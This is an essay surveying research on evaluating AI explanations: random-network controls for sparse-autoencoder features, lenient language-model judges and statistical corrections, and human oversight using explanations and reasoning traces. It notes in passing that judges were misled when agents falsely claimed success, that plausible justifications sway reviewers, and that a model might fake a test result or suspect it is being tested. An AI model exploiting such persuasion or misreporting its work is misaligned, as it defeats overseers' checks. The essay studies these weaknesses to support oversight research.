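The compute required depends on the method. A probe takes little compute to train, and some alternatives to full randomisation need only one run of the network or less. But a test of SAE features needs a new SAE for every random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each SAE, so 20 random networks would take ten days on a single GPU. That is feasible for a laboratory, but repeating it for every layer and every type of SAE would take a lot of compute.

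Running a method on a random network exposes only some of the ways an explanation can go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four, which the table illustrates with feature descriptions.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as which data the researchers used or how many things they tested | Twenty other passages would have led to a different description |
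| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A feature responds to three unrelated things, but the description can name only one |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Legal terms" and "formal obligations" fit every passage the researchers collected |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | A probe finds sentiment in a layer, and the researchers conclude that the layer computes it |

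Random networks are most useful against the last failure, and ordinary statistics can deal with much of the first. The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest problem and gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers switch off either unit, the output is still always correct, so the other unit alone seems to explain the network. Both explanations would easily beat a random network.

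An intervention would settle the matter, but more data of the same kind would not. With an input of 0, the researchers can force A to 1. The output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation based on B alone. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation based on A alone. Similarly, researchers can distinguish "legal terms" from "formal obligations" by adding a recipe to the passages, but not by using more random networks.

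### True descriptions that reveal nothing learned

One reply to these results is that the random networks did contain something to describe. Heap and colleagues offer a simple version of the argument. Suppose the input to a layer, *x*, is a combination of a few active causes, such as which word is present, plus some noise:

*x* = *Dz* + *ε*

Here *z* lists how active each cause is, with most entries zero, and *D* gives each cause its direction. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*, the result is

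*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *Wε*

The random layer changes the directions of the causes but leaves the same causes active in the same amounts. An SAE can learn the new directions. If one entry of *z* stands for the word "small", an SAE trained on the random layer's output can still find a feature for "small".

Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also passed data through small random networks with a nonlinear step. The output looked at least as sparse as the input, even when the input was plain noise. Random networks may therefore preserve sparse structure, create it, or both, and the researchers leave open which matters more in language models. In their noise-input control, where a token no longer had the same embedding each time, descriptions stopped predicting the features' activations, which suggests that descriptions work only when the input is consistent.

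In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter accepts the random-network result, attributes part of it to how the automated scoring works, and is not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model. The examples fit this view, since the scoring may have been too lenient towards "adjectives describing size", but the description of the "papers" feature was correct.

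A rater who approves the "papers" description is not being generous, because the question was whether the description fits the feature, and it does. Stricter raters would also approve it, as would raters who had just rejected a dozen descriptions that almost fit. The share of correct descriptions, *t*, could be as high in a random network as in a trained one, so measuring false acceptance more carefully can't show that the random network never learned anything.

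The mistake comes afterwards, if researchers present the approval rate as evidence of what the network has learned. The explanation "This feature activates on the word 'papers'" is true of the untrained network, but that network hasn't learned the concept of written documents, and no one asked the raters whether it had. The reply therefore defends the raters, and to some extent the SAEs, but it doesn't support the broader claim about what the network has learned.

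Subtracting one network's score from the other's would also be a mistake. Suppose 80% of descriptions are correct in both a trained network and a random one. The difference is zero, but the trained network may still have learned something. Its correct descriptions might include "words that impose a duty" and "sarcastic praise", while the random network's might all be about single words. Heap and colleagues likewise deny that their results show SAEs failing to capture what trained models have learned.

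Settling the question for a particular feature requires comparing it with individual features from random networks. Researchers could run the same passages through the trained network and several random ones, then find the random-network feature whose activations correlate most closely with those of the trained feature. A feature for "papers" would probably have a close match in every random network with a large enough SAE. A feature that activates on "must" in a contract and a recipe, but not when a reviewer calls a film "a must", would probably have no close match, because a random network is unlikely to separate the two uses so neatly.

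## Language models as raters of explanations

Controls such as swapped descriptions and randomised networks multiply the number of ratings a study needs, and people are too expensive to supply most of them. One published set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B has 425,984 features, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026). Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the price of crowd ratings to 72 cents per description, but rating one description of each feature would still cost about $307,000. Language models can supply far more ratings. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, 14 models produced almost nine million ratings, compared with about ten thousand from 216 people.

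In the usual tests of feature descriptions, a model predicts which passages activate the feature, and being generous does not make its predictions more accurate. Two checks of this approach are encouraging. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, an automated scorer had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on such a test and 0.50, the same as guessing, when the researchers shuffled the explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.69 between human scores and the scores from three such tests. Generosity becomes a problem when the model rates the explanation itself.

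### Compared with people

In the recommender study, people and language models rated the same explanations of film recommendations, which came in five kinds. A model wrote one kind without being told anything about the viewer's tastes or how the recommender worked, so it made those explanations up. People gave these invented explanations their highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, and the language models gave them 3.55, their second highest. Only one kind described the path the recommender had actually taken, usually in a single sentence. Both groups rated it lowest, with an average of 3.12 from people and 2.61 from the models. None of the raters could see the path, so they could hardly have known which explanations were true, and both groups preferred longer texts.

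In other comparisons, language models were sometimes more lenient than people and sometimes stricter. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three models passed explanations of software failures more readily than people did, especially on brevity, where the models passed about 90% and people passed 58%. In *OSReward* (2026), models judging whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer made three times as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections. But in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grading answers to legal questions accepted only 3% of the answers people considered wrong and rejected 15% of those people considered right.

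The legal questions had official answers, which make mistakes easier to identify. The judges in *OSReward* relied more on the agent's account of its actions than on the screenshots, so they often missed failures when the agent ended by claiming success. Judges may therefore be most lenient when the text they are judging is also their main source of information.

A model's ratings also depend on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models judged explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that would help someone reverse the decision from those that wouldn't (AUC 0.56 to 0.62). The high ratings may still be correct, since a request can have several problems and an explanation that names only one of them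 is still true. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would reverse the decision, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, reached an AUC of 0.97.

Some of the leniency could be acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put legal questions to five older models in several wordings and concluded that in English they lean towards "no", regardless of what "no" means in the question. That conclusion comes from comparing yes-or-no questions with questions that offered two named options, where the models may have favored the first option. "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" make a cleaner comparison, because a consistent model answers yes to exactly one of them. By Braun's counts, four of the five models leaned towards yes on these questions, answering yes to 60% to 65% of them, while GPT-4o answered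 yes to 49%.

### Judges that accept nearly everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured both error rates on a task where experts could establish the truth. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models classify every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling the feedback from five of those six took about 200 hours. The judge's task is similar to rating explanations of an AI model, although the feedback explains a student's program.

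Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this difference because about 92.5% of the feedback was valid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right that often.

A judge exactly at those two limits has a *d′* of about 1.08 and a *c* of about −1.21, which is a very strong lean towards yes. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but also 16.2% of the valid feedback, which gives a *d′* of 1.07 and a *c* of −0.45. It was therefore less willing to say yes than a judge at the limits, but no better at telling valid from invalid feedback.

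Majority voting doesn't help when most judges miss most errors. Suppose each of 14 judges independently rejects a quarter of invalid feedback. At least half of them would then reject a given invalid piece only 4% of the time. The actual majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because some mistakes were obvious to most judges. But more than a quarter of the invalid pieces were accepted by all 14.

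Jain and colleagues proposed a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four judges call it invalid. If the judges were independent, this would catch 48% of invalid feedback. It actually caught 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

Other studies also find that judges share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled several verdicts from the same model and estimated error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), another judge was confidently wrong in 84 cases, and the median verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them.

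The veto looks better as a way to estimate how much of a model's feedback is valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one of the six models. Majority voting's largest error was 4.8 points, after the researchers had repaired many missing verdicts, and the veto's was 2.8. But the veto's estimates are close partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, it would accept about 52 invalid pieces and reject about 42 valid ones. It would therefore put the valid share at 93.5% instead of 92.5%, despite accepting most of the invalid feedback.

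To reduce the error further, Jain and colleagues applied the approval equation to every pair of writer and judge. From the 196 observed approval rates, they jointly estimated 42 unknowns, which were each writer's share of valid feedback and each judge's two error rates. They used the expert labels to keep the estimates close to the truth. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one writer, the method did as well as the veto, and with labels for five, it reduced the error for the sixth to 1.2 points.

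That last figure is an average over six runs, each with a different writer left out, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six results. If the researchers had used no judges and guessed that the sixth writer was as good as the average of the other five, they would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, which is a modest gain.

### Plausible, empty and mismatched explanations

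Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how explanations affect 14 judge models that can process images by changing the explanation while keeping the answer fixed. Each judge saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate, and the proposed answer was wrong for 96 of them.

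GPT-5.4 mini wrote three kinds of plausible explanation: a plain justification of the answer, the chain of thought that had led to it, and arguments using 41 persuasion techniques. One control was a vacuous explanation, a fixed paragraph about examining the image carefully and weighing "all relevant factors". The other was a mismatched explanation, a chain of thought from another question in the same field, so a question about countries' GDP might come with reasoning about disease in Tajikistan.

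| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in *c* | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

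Plausible explanations made judges accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. The criterion moved clearly towards acceptance, while the average change in discriminability was small and could have been zero. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they still accepted it 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% of the time with the vacuous one.

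On average, a plain justification worked as well as the persuasive arguments, and the techniques with more persuasive rhetoric had no larger effect than the others. Persuasive explanations also misled the judges when they usually knew the answer. On 70 easy questions, the judges were right 93% of the time by themselves, but persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

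Two judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by about the same amount with plausible and vacuous explanations, so the content seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw a plausible explanation, and less so with the vacuous one. But on a second set of pictures, plausible explanations made Luna more accepting too. The commercial models all ran with reasoning switched off or at a low setting, which may have made them easier to sway. Ratings of wrong answers still rose, though, when the researchers asked judges to reason first.

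Instructions helped some judges. The most effective instruction, to be conservative about accepting answers, raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

An explanation's form alone did not persuade these judges, whereas people in the study by Eiband and colleagues trusted a nutrition app more after reading empty explanations. But the app's placebo promised the best result, while the vacuous paragraph left out the answer and ended with only "moderate confidence", which could explain the slight shift towards rejection. Adding "so the answer is Ethiopia" to the paragraph would make the two placebos more comparable. People's responses to placebos were also mixed, and in the SAL3 experiment, specific, plausible facts about similar cases swayed people much as plausible explanations swayed these judges.

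Mismatched explanations made the judges reject more than half of the right answers. This strong reaction isn't a sign of good judgment either, because their task was to decide whether the answer was right, and the explanation was irrelevant to that. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judgment error, where the judge lacks the knowledge to assess an answer, from a judgment bias, where something irrelevant to the answer's quality changes the verdict. The shifts in both directions are biases in this sense, since the answers stayed the same throughout.

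### Correcting for a judge's errors

Researchers can still use a lenient judge if they measure how lenient it is. They need a calibration set of explanations already known to be correct or incorrect, which the judge rates in the same way as the others. The shares it approves are estimates of TA and FA, which go into the approval equation. Lee and colleagues show how to carry the uncertainty in both estimates into the final result. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected share *t* is

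SE = √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² FA(1 − FA)/*m*₀ + *t*² TA(1 − TA)/*m*₁ ] / (TA − FA)

where *n* is the number of explanations under study, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct ones in the calibration set.

Suppose a judge approves 720 of 1,000 feature descriptions. In the calibration set, it approves 90 of 100 correct descriptions and 30 of 100 incorrect ones. The corrected share is (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 70%. The three terms under the root are about 0.00020, 0.00019 and 0.00044, which gives a standard error of 0.048 and a 95% interval from 61% to 79%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 72% with an interval from 69% to 75%, which is far too narrow.

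Most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set, so having the judge rate a million descriptions would only narrow the interval to between 62% and 78%. If experts instead labelled 200 descriptions drawn at random from the study and found 70% correct, those labels alone would give a narrower interval, from 64% to 76%.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a language model judge that makes both kinds of error equally often must have an error rate below about 15% to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited ratings. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A less accurate judge can still save labour if researchers reuse one calibration set for many studies and the judge's error rates stay the same.

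### When the correction fails

The calibration set doesn't need the same share of correct explanations as the study. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the correction remained unbiased when the calibration set had far more or far fewer correct items than the test set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also found this to be an advantage of the method. What has to match is how often the judge accepts incorrect explanations and how often it accepts correct ones. If only the false-acceptance rate changes, the corrected share is wrong by

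(1 − *t*) × (FA in use − FA in calibration) / (TA − FA in calibration)

In the example above, suppose the method's mistakes are more convincing than those in the calibration set, and the judge accepts 50% of them instead of 30%. The corrected share would be 80% when the true share is 70%, and the confidence interval would not account for this error.

The averages from Cai and colleagues provide a more extreme example. Suppose a team calibrates a judge on bare answers and then uses it on answers with plain justifications, and half of those answers are right. The judge would approve about 79% of them, and the corrected estimate of the share that are right would be 111%, which is impossible.

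A judge's error rate can also depend on which model it is assessing. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language-model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but they were lenient towards the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. A judge calibrated on weaker models would therefore overrate the strongest ones.

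*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts can make a comparison between models less accurate. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a shared calibration set increased this false deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TA − FA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). The correction magnifies any mismatch when it divides by a small difference.

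Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident mistake but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ did better. This method starts from the human labels for each model and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. It put Gemma ahead, but by too much (14.9 points). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds that such methods have the greatest advantage when the judge is close to guessing, but it leaves the case where error rates vary with item difficulty to future work.

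Fiedler recommends reporting TA − FA for each model, and the difference between models, before relying on a shared calibration set. Even a small difference doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9, and the interval for that deficit excluded zero.

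For explanations of neurons and features, the labels in the calibration set may also be wrong. Experts can check feedback on a student's program by running the code, but for most neurons nobody knows the correct description. If the people who label the set approve near misses, a judge that also approves them will appear accurate, and the correction won't remove its generosity. Using features that a computer can verify, with near misses written for them, avoids this problem, but these cases are easy, so the judge's error rates on them may underestimate its error rates on other features.

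## Explanations used to oversee AI systems

When an AI system recommends a decision and gives its reasons, an organisation may ask a person to read the reasons and approve the recommendation, and count that approval as a check. This assumes that someone who can see why the system reached its answer will notice when the answer is wrong. The quality of the check depends on TA, here the share of right recommendations that reviewers approve, and FA, the share of wrong ones they approve. An approval multiplies the odds that the recommendation is right by TA / FA.

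Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and reviewers who see its explanations approve 90% of its right recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones. The recommendations they approve are then right 84% of the time, but the explanations may not have caused this small improvement. If the same reviewers would have approved 85% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones without explanations, the approved recommendations would have been right 87% of the time, so the explanations made the check worse. A study therefore can't show that explanations help with oversight unless some reviewers see the recommendations alone.

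### Doctors, fraud analysts and competition screeners

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, made this comparison with 85 doctors and medical students, who each read 80 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI assistant suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants saw only the suggestion for a quarter of the X-rays. For the rest, they also saw a heatmap, a written explanation or both. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they sounded like a colleague's notes.

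Across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, but written explanations led to lower accuracy than heatmaps in some cases and higher accuracy in others. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. Both results follow if text makes people agree with suggestions more often. Participants agreed with 67.3% of suggestions when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

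Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Clinical correctness is separate from faithfulness. It is also separate from whether the suggestion was right, because an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. Those explanations were the most misleading. When the suggestion was wrong and the explanation was in the more accurate half, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than without an explanation. Telling reviewers to check an explanation's facts wouldn't protect them here, since many of those facts would be true.

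The result for text and heatmaps together is more encouraging. When the quality of the explanation matched the suggestion (good explanations with right suggestions, poor ones with wrong suggestions), participants did best with the combination, 7.1 points above text alone and 4.5 above heatmaps alone. A heatmap on the wrong part of the lung may reveal a mistake that readers would miss in fluent text. But outside a study, nobody knows in advance which explanations match. The figures are also predictions from a statistical model, and several cover only small subsets of the cases.

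Participants spent 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with a written explanation and 36.0 seconds on one without, so their mistakes didn't come from skipping the text. They also didn't notice the problem. On average, they ranked the assistant with text first and the one with heatmaps last, and they thought the heatmap assistant was 17% less accurate than the text one, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

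The study did not test explanations swapped between patients with the same suggested diagnosis, so it can't separate the effect of what the text says from the effect of showing any paragraph.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues included worthless explanations in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real orders from an online shop, 500 in each of seven conditions. A deployed model had given every order a risk score, and the analysts could approve the order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The explanations listed six properties of the order, in green if they lowered the score and red if they raised it. Three sets of explanations came from standard methods. A fourth listed properties chosen at random, and a fifth listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's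 timestamp.

The researchers measured mistakes in money. They estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs the shop three times the order's value, and that blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value. The 0.8 consists of 0.5 for the chance of losing the sale and 0.3 for the chance of losing the customer's future orders. The "revenue lost" in the table is the total cost of mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

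| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random properties | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
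| With irrelevant properties | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. Real explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions. Analysts caught less fraud with every kind of explanation than with the score alone. But only about 15% of the orders were fraudulent, or about 75 per condition, so these differences could be due to chance.

The analysts, however, said they were sure of their decision over 10 points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. With random and irrelevant explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information they had much lower. These professionals were not generous raters, since they recognised nonsense and marked it down, as some participants did with random highlights on tweets. But they made equally good decisions with the nonsense, so their ability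 to tell real explanations from fake ones doesn't show that the real ones were useful to them.

The study's weaknesses are that it had only three analysts, although no others were available for this work, and that they went through the conditions in sequence. They saw real explanations after the score alone, so some of the added confidence may have come from practice. Practice can't explain why confidence then fell with the random and irrelevant explanations, which came last. By then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations, which would make the worthless ones look less harmful than they are.

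In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, explanations had appeared to improve accuracy. Half of the orders in that experiment were fraudulent, every mistake counted equally and the analysts couldn't escalate a case. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions at once and used more orders, so it isn't clear which change removed the benefit. How mistakes are counted does matter in this data. Compared with order details alone, the risk score raised accuracy by almost six points but barely changed the revenue lost, because it mostly helped analysts avoid blocking legitimate customers, which loses less revenue than approving a fraudulent order.

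The third experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. Lane's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an early manuscript, describes how 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries on health equity should advance. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendations, and some saw its recommendations with written rationales. The published version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports on 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working alone. Adding rationales increased compliance further but didn't further improve the quality of decisions.

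A later version of the paper, as quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. According to that version, rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects a wrong recommendation, and led screeners to turn down more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The two versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than screeners working alone, but in both, adding the rationale increased agreement without improving quality.

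The panel's decisions are only opinions about which ventures look promising, so some of the "wrong" rejections may have been defensible. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows Whitepaper* also reports that the AI help brought reviewers, especially novices, closer to the experts, and that a screening tool later halved the time needed for more than 2,900 applications. These benefits are good reasons to show screeners a recommendation, but they don't support adding a rationale.

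The published MIT Solve result would have looked like a success for explanations if the study had not included a group that saw recommendations without rationales, since people with rationales did better than people working alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study for lacking such a group. Its five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels better with a model's predictions and explanations than with neither, but none of them saw the predictions alone.

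### Reading a model's reasoning

Language models now often write pages of reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer reviewers more than a short rationale does. If the text records how the model worked, a reader can look for the point where the reasoning went wrong. To do that, the reader must be able to see which steps led to which.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on easy school mathematics problems. They chose a target sentence in the reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model continue from just before the target. If the model wrote something with a different meaning, the target depended on the deleted sentence. They repeated this for the other earlier sentences, except the one immediately before the target. The models always chose their most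 probable next word, so random variation couldn't cause a change.

Each question showed the reasoning up to the target and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to find the only one that the target depended on. As a hint, they also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions, with a bonus for high scores.

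Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who had studied science, already knew about reasoning text, or took longer over a question did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, so they clearly weren't guessing, but the popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

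The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. All participants answered the same 50 questions, so a different set might produce noticeably different scores.

One of the questions suggests a reason for the low scores. In the problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the right answer is another option, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the restatement changes nothing, presumably because the model can still read the sprint length in the problem itself. Deleting the step-by-step remark makes the model start on something else.

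The target does depend, in the ordinary sense, on the sentence that mentions 60 metres, and a participant who chose that sentence understood the mathematics. The experiment measured only whether people can predict what prompts a model's next sentence. Deleting one sentence at a time also fails to detect reliance on a fact that appears twice. So the 29% doesn't show that readers would misjudge what a model's final answer depends on. A more useful test for oversight would ask readers to predict whether changing a step changes the final answer, then make the change and check.

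The experiment undermines one common use of reasoning text. A reviewer who says "it noticed X, and that's why it did Y" is making the kind of claim that participants got wrong, and a second reviewer's agreement adds little. Other uses are less affected. For example, if a model writes that it is going to fake a test result, a monitor can flag it without knowing which sentence led to which.

### False trust

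In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reasoning text helps people recognise a wrong answer. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

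The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's full reasoning, and the third saw a summary of it, which is closer to what most companies show their users. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments afterwards.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If *t* is the share of all answers that are right, then

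false trust = (1 − *t*) × FA / [*t* × TA + (1 − *t*) × FA]

Here *t* is 0.5. The last column of the table gives the discriminability that follows from the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (TA) | Wrong answers accepted (FA) | False trust | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
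| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

The paper's figures don't fully support its conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, and all four groups that saw one were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Full reasoning and two-sided arguments did about equally well.

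People who saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers 7.3 percentage points less often than people who saw nothing, the largest such reduction, and they still accepted more right ones. An overseer would want this pattern if mistakes do serious harm. But each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of around 14 points, and the reduction could easily be due to chance. The 14.6-point increase in right answers accepted with full reasoning is just outside that margin, and it might not remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

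False trust also depends on how often the system is right, not only on the type of explanation. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been 9.1% with no explanation, 8.0% with a one-sided argument and 7.1% with two-sided ones. By this measure, a one-sided argument looks better than no explanation even though people accept more wrong answers with it, because they also accept many more right ones. FA itself is the better measure for someone who needs a system to stop mistakes.

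Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83.0% of one-sided arguments and 56.5% of full reasoning texts. These ratings are in the wrong order, because DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments and played no part in producing the answers. The reasoning text came from R1's process, though it may not be a faithful account of it.

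When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The results suggest that reviewers' objections are more reliable than their approval. Among everyone who saw the full reasoning, 65% of rejected answers were wrong, while 58% of accepted answers were right. The results can't show that liking an explanation makes people worse judges, because the researchers didn't control which texts people found helpful, and texts that lead to wrong answers may be more confused.

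### Putting internal states into words

A model's written reasoning may leave out what an overseer most wants to know, such as that the model suspects it is being tested. Natural language autoencoders are an attempt to read this from inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

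A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts with an activation, the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal state at one point in a text. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives these numbers in place of a word and writes a short explanation. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from the explanation alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes and so nobody can directly check whether the explanation is accurate.

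The best evidence for the tool comes from cases where researchers confirmed an explanation by other means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, though critical of the method, describes several:

- Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, and at the line break the explanation mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse", had the reconstructor convert both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time.
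- Explanations of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 described an English-speaking user as Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which translated prompts came with untranslated responses.
- A model ignored the output of a rigged tool. The explanation mentioned an answer it had stored earlier, and a separate method for tracing the model's computation agreed.

None of these depends on a reader finding the explanation convincing. In the second case, the explanations would have been useful even if most of their details had been wrong, because they helped researchers decide where to look. But a few successes can't show how often explanations would mislead researchers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds that a successful edit shows that the state affects the behaviour, but not that the words describe the state correctly. The explanation might present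 a state as a belief when it actually represents the task instructions, and the edit would work equally well.

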